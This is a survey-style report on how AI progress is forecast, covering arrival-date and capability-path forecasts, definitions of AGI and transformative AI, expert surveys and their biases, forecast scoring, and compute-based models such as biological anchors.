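# Forecasting AI: the path of capabilities and the date of arrival

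## What a date forecast and a path forecast each say

AI forecasters estimate how much money and computing power will go into AI, what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them, and when those systems will match humans across most kinds of work. Forecasters survey researchers, run prediction markets, extend past trends, and model how computing power turns into ability. Governments and companies use the results when they plan laws, investments and safety measures.

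Most of these forecasts take one of two forms. A *date forecast*, which many people in the field call a timeline, is a single estimate or a probability distribution for when AI will cross a stated final threshold. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* gives a typical one, a more than 50% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by 2035, where AGI means a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. The AI company Anthropic made a bolder forecast in March 2025. It expected "powerful AI", with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines this forecast with some scepticism.

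A *path forecast* is a forecast of how one or more measures of AI will change over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places AI models on one combined scale of test performance and finds that the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If that trend continues, the best models will score around 4.4 units by October 2028. This projection doesn't give an arrival date, because nobody has said which score would count as arrival.

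### The threshold-crossing formula

Write C(t) for the capability of the best AI at time t, and θ for the threshold. The arrival date T is the first time at which capability reaches the threshold:

T = min { t : C(t) ≥ θ }

Statisticians call the time at which a quantity first reaches a threshold a first hitting time. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for the moment when a machine's vibration first exceeds its safety limit. In much AI forecasting, as *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) describes, forecasters choose an indicator, estimate how fast it changes, and solve for the date on which it crosses the threshold. For example, an indicator that stands at 1 today and doubles every six months will reach 64 after six doublings, or three years. If it actually doubles every nine months, it will take four and a half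 years.

A forecast of the path of capabilities implies an arrival date once a threshold is chosen, but a date and a threshold give only one point on the path. Capability could climb steadily to that point, or stay flat for years and then jump, and the date forecast would be the same. The date also doesn't show what happens after the threshold is crossed, such as how quickly AI goes from about human level at AI research to far beyond it (the speed of takeoff).

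Path forecasts are uncertain, and the way a forecaster expresses that uncertainty limits what anyone can compute from the forecast. A single line gives one date with no probability. With a large set of simulated paths, one can count the share that first cross the threshold in each year, which gives a distribution of dates. Many forecasters publish something in between, a separate range for each future year. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that such ranges are not always enough to answer questions about the path as a whole.

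The best score that any AI system has achieved so far can never fall, so the chance that AI has crossed θ by 2030 equals the chance that the best score is above θ in 2030. This shortcut doesn't work for revenue, which can fall. Yearly probabilities also don't determine the gap between two thresholds. Suppose AI reaches a lower threshold in 2027 or 2029, with equal chances, and a higher one in 2029 or 2031, also with equal chances. The same yearly probabilities are consistent with a gap that is certain to be two years and with one that is equally likely to be zero or four years.

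### Inputs, capability and adoption

C(t) stands for capability, but path forecasts also cover what goes into AI and what people do with it.

*Inputs* are money, chips, data, research effort and training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations developers use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), not operations per second. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so forecasters also track effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), multiplies the growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, spending and algorithmic efficiency to get about a tenfold increase in effective compute per year, a doubling time of 3.6 months. Such growth is easiest to read on a logarithmic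 scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor and steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

*Capability* is what systems can do. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark becomes saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. The evaluation organisation METR reports a newer measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. At 50%, a two-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

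*Adoption* is the use of AI in work and products. Forecasters measure it by users, hours of work assisted or revenue, and economists also study its effect on productivity and jobs.

These quantities influence one another, but each can change without the others. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capability will grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between, even if effective compute keeps growing exponentially. Capability scores can also rise without new training. Costa points out that a benchmark result depends on the model, the version of the test, the prompts and software around the model, the computing budget while it runs, and the scoring procedure, so changing the budget may change the same model's score. Public data on compute and capability are also limited. Of the 62 AI systems in Costa's audit, only seven have both an estimate of training compute and a METR 50% time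 horizon.

Capability can get ahead of adoption because laws, habits and politics limit how systems are used, or because a company keeps its best system to itself. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of mass surveillance, which was already possible with enough funding, though whether it happened depended more on politics than on technology. Adoption can also grow while the best systems stay the same, because existing abilities get cheaper. Since 2023 the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year by one estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite, and thirteenfold by another.

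Researchers disagree about how long adoption will lag behind capabilities. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* uses the history of electricity, computers and the internet to argue that AI's economic effects will take decades, however capable the models are. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, accept that factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. But they point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Both can be true because signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory, so anyone forecasting adoption needs to specify how they are measuring it.

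### What the common thresholds include

Sarma and colleagues observe that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right. So it matters whether a threshold measures capability or adoption. Most of the terms in the table come from a few sources. Karnofsky (2016) set out the idea of transformative AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, defined it differently. The wording of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compare nine definitions of AGI in *Position*, including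 the one in OpenAI's charter.

| Term | What has to be true | Is adoption part of it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI, general usage | A system is at least as capable as a human at most tasks | No |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Disputed |
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | No |
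| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | No |
| Transformative AI, Karnofsky | AI brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution | Yes |
| Transformative AI, *Forecasting Transformative AI* | AI replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work | Yes |

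Full automation of labour is the entry readers most often get wrong. Sarma and colleagues write that it requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Some respondents may have made the same mistake, which Grace and colleagues list as one possible reason the median dates for HLMI and full automation are almost seventy years apart, even though the two events are nearly identical.

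OpenAI's definition is harder to classify. Morris and colleagues note that realising economic value implies deployment, and they would rather count a system as AGI once it has the potential to do the work. AI Snake Oil rejects that change, arguing that whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends on what companies and laws allow it to do, which no laboratory test of the system can establish. Both positions create a problem for forecasters. A threshold that includes adoption is easier to observe but may be reached long after AI gains the capability that a safety regulator cares about, while AI could cross a pure capability threshold well before anyone can demonstrate that it has.

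Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, and one branch of it concerns capability alone: systems able to do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, at a cost similar to that of human workers. He says that neither definition strictly implies the other. Forecasters may also mean different dates, either the year the decisive system exists or the year society has visibly changed. Two people who both forecast "transformative AI by 2040" may therefore expect the same events a decade or more apart.

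### Probabilities and how to score them

A good date forecast is a probability distribution, a curve that gives for each year the chance that the event has happened by then. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each researcher's three points, and averaged the curves. The median is the year in which the curve reaches 50%, and it doesn't show how widely the probability is spread. The survey's median for HLMI was 2047, but the same curve gave a 10% chance by 2027. Genewein and colleagues warn that when growth is exponential, small uncertainties become so large that a median may be of little use to a decision-maker.

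Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking calibration takes many resolved forecasts, and well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. The Brier score rewards both calibration and informativeness. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

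A date forecast can be scored before the event arrives, as *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows for problems such as when a river will flood. For each date up to today, the forecast gave a probability that the event would have happened by then, and each of those probabilities has a Brier score. The sum of these scores is a fair score for that part of the forecast. A similar test works for a median date but not for a mean date.

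Scoring forecasters only on events that have already happened favours those who expect events too early. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that fail at random times and stopped observing them after four months, when about 21% had failed. Judged on those failures alone, a forecaster who systematically expected failure too early got the best score, ahead of one who had the same information and used it correctly. Grading AI forecasters only on the feats that AI has already achieved creates the same bias.

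It is hard to judge a forecaster on a single arrival date, even with a fair score. If HLMI has not arrived by the end of 2026, a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance by then scores 0.0025 and one who gave it 30% scores 0.09, but one outcome is not enough to tell skill from luck. A path forecast can be checked every year, often on several measures, so the evidence accumulates. These checks are not independent, since one wrong assumption about growth can make all the forecast values wrong.

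### Milestones

A milestone is a dated event on the way to the final threshold, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It has a lower θ in the formula, so forecasting one milestone is a date forecast, and forecasting a series of them gives a rough path. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving long-standing problems in mathematics. They counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Morris and colleagues instead define levels of general ability. "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, "Expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile and "Exceptional" AGI the 99th.

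Milestones resolve sooner than final thresholds, so they are useful for checking a forecaster's accuracy. They are weaker evidence about general capability, because AI's abilities are uneven and a system can excel at mathematics while failing at ordinary office work. The order of events also matters. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities in hacking or biological research may come before AGI on any definition. In that case, a security agency with a perfect forecast of AGI's date would still be unprepared.

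AI Snake Oil goes further and denies that AGI is an event worth dating. It argues that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would be unclear and would give no one a reason to act differently, unlike a nuclear explosion, which was unmistakable and had immediate consequences. Sarma and colleagues still want dated scenarios for planning, but they tie reassessment to narrower signs, such as AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own. This disagreement rests on how reliable date and path forecasts are and which decisions each can inform, and anyone who relies on a forecast has to answer both questions.

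## Asking experts and crowds for an arrival date

The most direct way to get a date forecast is to ask people for one. Researchers have surveyed AI specialists since at least 2009, forecasting platforms collect estimates from anyone who signs up, and company leaders volunteer dates in essays and interviews. Most of these dates are still in the future, so nobody can check their accuracy yet. For now, a reader has to judge them by the question asked, who answered it, and whether the answers are consistent with each other.

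### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Grace and colleagues at the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. They invite researchers who recently published at leading AI venues, which were two conferences in 2016 and 2022, and five conferences and a journal in 2023. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimate the chance that HLMI will be feasible within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The dates below are the years in which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

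| Round | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date hardly changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The change is too large to be sampling noise. The 10% date, at the early end of the forecast, moved only from 2029 to 2027. The date for full automation of labour first moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up respondents' view of advanced AI in the fourth round as "sooner than we thought", but that round was held in December 2024, so the answers are now two years old.

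A response rate of 15% could bias the results if people with strong views answer more often. To limit this in the 2023 round, AI Impacts wrote individually to about 20,000 researchers, paid those who took part, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", according to the *FAQ* on its methods. Some bias remained because researchers with a first degree from Asia, who expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did, were less likely to respond. A fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

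Other surveys drew on much narrower groups. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) discusses Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013. Of their 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 came from a list of the most-cited AI researchers. People who attend AGI conferences have usually already decided that AGI is worth working on.

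A more recent group, volunteers in a public exercise to forecast AI progress in 2025, gave a median of 2030 for HLMI, 17 years earlier than the 2023 survey. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that their forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were about right. This counts in their favour, but a good one-year forecast of test scores is weak evidence about when machines will do every task better than people.

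Surveys can also define the same abbreviation differently. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), HLMI stood for "human-level machine intelligence" and required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Grace and colleagues' definition covers every task. The first threshold is easier to reach, so plotting both surveys' HLMI forecasts together would mix differences in definition with changes in opinion.

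Grace and colleagues combine the answers by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed shape often used for waiting times, to each person's answers and then averaging the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. A gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent a researcher who thinks HLMI may never arrive. The average also doesn't show how much researchers disagree. If a tenth of them were certain of HLMI by 2027 and the rest gave it no chance, the average would be 10%, the same as if everyone had answered 10%. The confidence band around the average curve narrowed between 2022 and 2023, but only because more people answered. Grace and colleagues say that respondents' predictions had not converged.

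### How wording moves the date

The odd gap between HLMI and full automation of labour exceeds sixty years in all three rounds in the table, not just in 2023. Researchers were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so the gap can't come from different kinds of researcher answering each one.

Besides possible confusion with adoption, Grace and colleagues point to differences in how the questions were set up. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about full automation, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last automated. Thinking hard about that occupation first may well lead someone to give a later date. Nobody has established which explanation is right. Anyone who quotes 2047 as "what AI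 researchers expect" is using the earlier of two answers to nearly the same question.

Changing only the form of the HLMI question also changes the answer. In 2023, the median was 17 years away among people given fixed probabilities and 34 years away among people given fixed years. Sarma and colleagues put such framing effects at 10 to 15 years when the definition stays the same, so the 17-year gap in 2023 is a little larger than usual. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate and give them equal weight.

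The surveyed researchers also estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they joined it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median projection of 19 years, close to the 24 years from the direct HLMI question and far from the 93 years for full automation. This is some support for the HLMI date, although each projection covers only one field and assumes that progress won't speed up.

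The shift in forecasts between 2022 and 2023 is more reliable than the dates themselves. The team repeats nearly identical questions, so a distortion that affects every round about equally will largely cancel out in a comparison between rounds. Even the 34-year answer was shorter than the 37 years given by the whole 2022 sample.

### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus is a website where users forecast questions with written resolution rules and earn or lose points once the outcome is known. It publishes a combined forecast that gives more weight to users with better records. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes the site's two most popular questions about general AI. The easier one asks for a system that can pass the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder one asks for a system that can answer questions on any subject at an expert level, succeed in programming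 interviews and assemble a Lego set. Both also require the system to explain its choices to judges and to pass a Turing test, in which the judges try to tell it from a human.

Such a question resolves only when AI meets the last condition on the list. If the conditions have arrival dates T₁, T₂ and so on, the date of the whole is

T = max(T₁, T₂, …)

provided that one system must meet all of them and later systems keep the abilities of earlier ones. Slow progress with robot hands could therefore delay resolution for years after AI had met every other condition. Even so, Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus estimates have fallen from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, including on questions with a robotics condition. That puts them around 2030. Both questions set a lower bar than HLMI, so part of the distance from the survey's 2047 is a difference in definition.

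Metaculus users, unlike most survey respondents, have a track record of forecasts. Alexander cites data that the forecaster Vasco Grilo collected on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The Metaculus forecast beat a simple rule based on how often similar events had happened before, but by a smaller margin on AI questions (0.88 points, against 1.25 for all questions). Most Metaculus questions close within a month or a year, so this record gives only limited support to forecasts of more distant dates.

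Even a percentage may not be the probability it appears to be. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, its panel of AI experts, to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a "rapid" progress scenario. The average answer was 23%. An expert who was certain that rapid progress would not happen could still answer 23% if she expected about a quarter of her colleagues to choose the rapid scenario. The institute first reported the figure as an ordinary probability, then corrected the wording after criticism, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

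### Company leaders

Some of the earliest dates come from people who run AI companies. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed leaders of frontier laboratories among the forecasters who expected AGI within one to four years, or between 2027 and 2030. Anthropic has forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is months away.

Leaders rarely publish a full probability distribution, and news reports tend to pick out its early end. In November 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported experts' view that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Someone who gives a 10% chance by 2027 and a median date of 2035 could agree with that statement, and so could someone who thinks 2027 is the most likely year. Superintelligence is also a higher threshold than AGI, so this date isn't directly comparable with those above.

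Company leaders know about their unreleased models, but they also have products to sell and investors to persuade. Amodei (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, concedes part of this in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he worries that companies praising AI's benefits can sound like propagandists. Few of the leaders' predictions have reached their deadlines, and most of those were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and counted four as misses, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and judged company leaders only slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb was that what they expected in six months took six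 to 18 months. These findings are compatible because the Ledger selects the most prominent predictions and counts one that comes true a few months late as a miss.

Many people who work at AI companies also expect advanced AI to arrive early. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff but only 5% of US workers thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier laboratories. Insiders may be better informed, or people who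 expect fast progress may be more likely to join an AI company, and neither study can separate these explanations.

### Tests before the date arrives

Forecasts can be tested for coherence long before their dates arrive, because equivalent questions should get equivalent answers. The HLMI surveys fail this test, and Alexander found the same problem in a much smaller question from 2016. Researchers answered 2020 when asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to classify images in a certain way, but they answered 50% when asked for the chance that it could do so by 2026.

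Another test is whether the predicted date stays stable as time passes. The writer Charles Platt observed that forecasts of human-level AI always seem to lie about 30 years ahead, a pattern now called Platt's law. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found something similar in a 2012 study of 95 older predictions. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, and experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and of predictions that had already failed. Critics still use such findings against newer surveys, as Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* does in its coverage of the 2023 round. But Armstrong and Sotala studied people who had chosen to make a public prediction, whereas Grace and colleagues invited a whole field to answer.

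The HLMI surveys don't follow Platt's law. *2022 AI expert survey results* notes that the forecast time to HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, about what one would expect if researchers had a fixed date in mind. But Alexander calculates that the typical forecast date for the smaller milestones moved three years later over those six years, halfway between staying at the same date and staying the same number of years away.

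Careful forecasters can predict the same wait for human-level AI year after year. Suppose it depends on a breakthrough that has a 2.3% chance of happening each year, regardless of what came before. The median wait is then 30 years, and it will still be 30 years next year if the breakthrough hasn't happened.

Forecasts that put past events in the future are harder to excuse. Grace and colleagues kept some achieved milestones in the 2022 survey so that it would match the earlier one. The AI Pluribus had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, and Alexander's judges agreed that this met the poker milestone. The median respondent in 2022 expected that milestone to be met in 2027.

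### The expected-revision test

A well-made probability forecast should have an expected revision of zero. Write P(now) for the probability that a forecaster gives today to HLMI by 2040, and P(next year) for the probability that she will give to the same event a year from now. Then

P(now) = E[P(next year)]

where E is the average over everything she thinks she might learn in between, weighted by how likely it is. Say she gives 40% today, and thinks that the coming year's news is equally likely to move her to 50% or to 30%. The average is 40%, as it should be. If she expected to be at 50% on average next year, she would already have reason to say 50% today.

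A forecaster who updates correctly should expect no change, on average, in her probabilities or her mean date, but this rule does not hold for the median, which most surveys report. For example, a forecaster might give 60% to arrival in 2030 and 40% to arrival in 2060, which makes her median 2030. Next year's news is equally likely to raise the 60% to 80% or lower it to 40%, so the average stays at 60%. Her median will stay at 2030 in the first case and move to 2060 in the second. On average it will move 15 years later, even though she has made no mistake.

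The rule also does not determine how often revisions go each way. A forecaster may expect many small moves in one direction and a small chance of a large move in the other. For example, if another year passes without AI arriving and there is no other news, her date should move slightly later.

It is unclear whether years of movement towards earlier dates show bias. Sarma and colleagues take the movement as a stronger signal because it appears across surveys, markets and models that project from computing power (such as the biological anchors model), which they consider independent. The methods aren't fully independent, since researchers, Metaculus users and modellers all saw ChatGPT at about the same time, and one big surprise could have moved all their forecasts.

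The surveys contain only a few revisions from which to infer a steady trend. The HLMI median moved earlier in 2022 and 2023, and apparently in 2024. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would be towards earlier dates one time in eight. Other dates in the same surveys moved in both directions. The date for full automation of labour moved later before it moved earlier, and of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, researchers had moved 15 later and three earlier. The contacted population also changed, and only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, so these changes are mostly not the same people revising their forecasts.

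The poker answer is better evidence of bias than the run of earlier dates. Forecasters can't be blamed for failing to foresee a surprise, but Pluribus had been public for three years. Some of the 13-year jump in 2023 probably came from researchers catching up with progress they could have known about in 2022. We can't tell how much from the medians, and ChatGPT was also new information.

Not all revisions have gone in the same direction. Late in 2025 some forecasters gave later dates than before, including the AI Futures Project, whose AI 2027 scenario had made very early dates famous. Someone who noticed the trend toward earlier dates that summer, and made her own date earlier in anticipation, would have seen well-informed forecasters move theirs later within months. By November 2026, Croxton was reporting on experts who thought superintelligence could be a year away.

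## Forecasting training compute and algorithmic progress

A forecaster can calculate a date for human-level AI from how fast the inputs to AI are growing, instead of asking people for one. Training compute is the usual starting point, because companies order chips and build data centres well before they train the models that will use them. Sarma and colleagues think compute trends have predictive value because the trends follow from the economics of hardware and from investors' bets with their own money. But the calculation also depends on how fast algorithms are improving and how much compute human-level AI would take, which are both much harder to estimate.

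### Multiplying the growth rates

The compute that goes into a training run is a product of three quantities:

training compute = dollars' worth of chips × operations per second per dollar × seconds of training

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Yearly growth factors multiply too. If a developer doubles the value of the chips it uses, gets 1.5 times as much performance per dollar and trains for 1.1 times as long, its training compute grows by a factor of 3.3. If better algorithms also halve the compute needed to reach a given result, effective compute grows by a factor of 6.6.

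Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is four- to sixfold a year, which over five years compounds to between 1,000-fold and almost 8,000-fold growth. The largest training run with a published estimate there is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though many developers of closed models no longer disclose their training compute.

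The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year. Together these imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the measured rate. Training costs already include the effect of longer runs, so a forecaster who also multiplies by duration counts it twice. The 49% is an average over sudden jumps. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

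### Limits from chips, power, money and data

Epoch AI expects these trends to continue through 2030, but some can't continue much beyond that. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half as fast as training compute. A developer can outpace the chip supply for a while by using a larger share of the world's chips or running them for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that the computing power used in frontier training runs was growing about as fast as the world's stock of Nvidia chips (2.4-fold and 2.3-fold a year), so longer runs accounted for part of the faster growth in training compute.

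Training compute can grow faster than the chip supply if runs get longer or if the largest run uses a bigger share of the world's AI compute, but neither can continue indefinitely. If runs started at 100 days and got 30% longer every year, after five years a run would take about a year, and its chips and methods would be outdated by the time it finished. If runs stopped getting longer while training compute grew five times a year and the chip supply grew 2.5 times, the largest run's share would double every year. A share that began at 5% would reach 80% after four years.

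Power is growing more slowly than compute, but new chips do more work per watt. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Epoch AI calculates that reaching 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would mean growth of 2.5 times a year, down from three times a year between 2023 and 2025. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so developers have already planned or started most of the large sites they will use in 2028. This makes compute one of the easier things in AI to forecast two years ahead.

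Money is a tighter limit over a longer period. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year. If OpenAI's compute spending tripled each year for three more years, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029. Unless revenue grows almost as quickly, growth in spending will have to slow before then.

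When data will run short is harder to predict. Longterm Wiki, citing Epoch AI, estimates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text (a token is a word or part of one) and that developers will exhaust them between 2026 and 2032. Developers can stretch the supply by reusing text, generating more of it with AI, or training on problems with checkable answers. Forecasters can therefore extend the present compute trend to 2028 with some confidence, but a forecast for 2035 should allow for slower growth.

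### The biological anchors model

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned compute trends into the most influential date forecast of the early 2020s. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed it in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The model worked as follows:

1. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody could observe this, so she used quantities from biology as "anchors". Several started from the computing capacity of the human brain and varied the length of the tasks that the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another counted all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution. She gave each anchor a weight and combined them.
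2. She assumed that better algorithms would reduce the requirement every year.
3. She projected how much compute a developer could buy each year, using trends in chip prices and in companies' willingness to spend. The starting point was GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, which took about 10²³ FLOP.
4. She compared the requirement with the affordable compute to find when AI would probably arrive. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

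If growth is constant, the calculation reduces to one line. Write R for the requirement with today's algorithms, C for the largest training run today, g for the yearly growth of physical compute and a for the yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency:

years to arrival = log₁₀(R / C) ÷ log₁₀(g × a)

The numerator is the gap in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and the denominator is how many orders of magnitude effective compute gains each year. This is the threshold-crossing formula from the start of the report, with effective compute in place of capability.

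### Which inputs held up

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of both models with data and projections from Epoch AI. The table gives growth per year. The 2.8 is derived by dividing 3.6 by 1.3 and is not a published figure.

| Input | Cotra and Davidson | Crox, using Epoch AI's figures |
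| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical compute | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, which coincidentally turned out to be close to the growth in physical compute alone. Crox's figure for physical compute is lower than the factor of five a year that Epoch AI now measures, perhaps because he also drew on companies' plans for the next few years.

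Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and chip prices, and so in 2020 foresaw most of the data centre boom. They underestimated algorithmic progress, which accounts for about three-quarters of their shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. They also made the smaller mistake of leaving out the lengthening of training runs. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

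The one-line formula gives dates similar to those from Davidson's model. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to the requirement at roughly twelve orders of magnitude. Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in 21.6 years, in about 2042, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in 11.7 years, in about 2032. The match is partly luck, since Davidson's growth rates change over time, but it shows how much the result depends on a single rate.

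Cotra had based that rate mainly on one paper. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7 times a year. Cotra lowered this to 1.3 because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test like AlexNet's, but not for a transformative system that nobody has built. She also thought such a system might need separate advances in several areas, such as vision and language.

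Cotra's reasons were sensible, but her adjustment was in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is faster on hard ones, where researchers haven't yet made the easy improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Cotra wrote at the time that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model.

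To illustrate the effect of this one input, suppose the remaining gap is six orders of magnitude, half the original twelve. The table shows how many years it would take to close the gap at different growth rates.

| Physical compute per year | Algorithms 1.3 times | Algorithms 1.7 times | Algorithms 3 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 times | 11.7 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| 4.5 times | 7.8 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

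If physical compute grows by a factor of 4.5 a year, the forecast date is two and a half years later when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 1.3 a year than when it grows by a factor of 3. If physical compute grows only as fast as the current chip supply, by a factor of 2.5 a year, the difference is almost five years. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress therefore matters more in a forecast that expects compute growth to slow.

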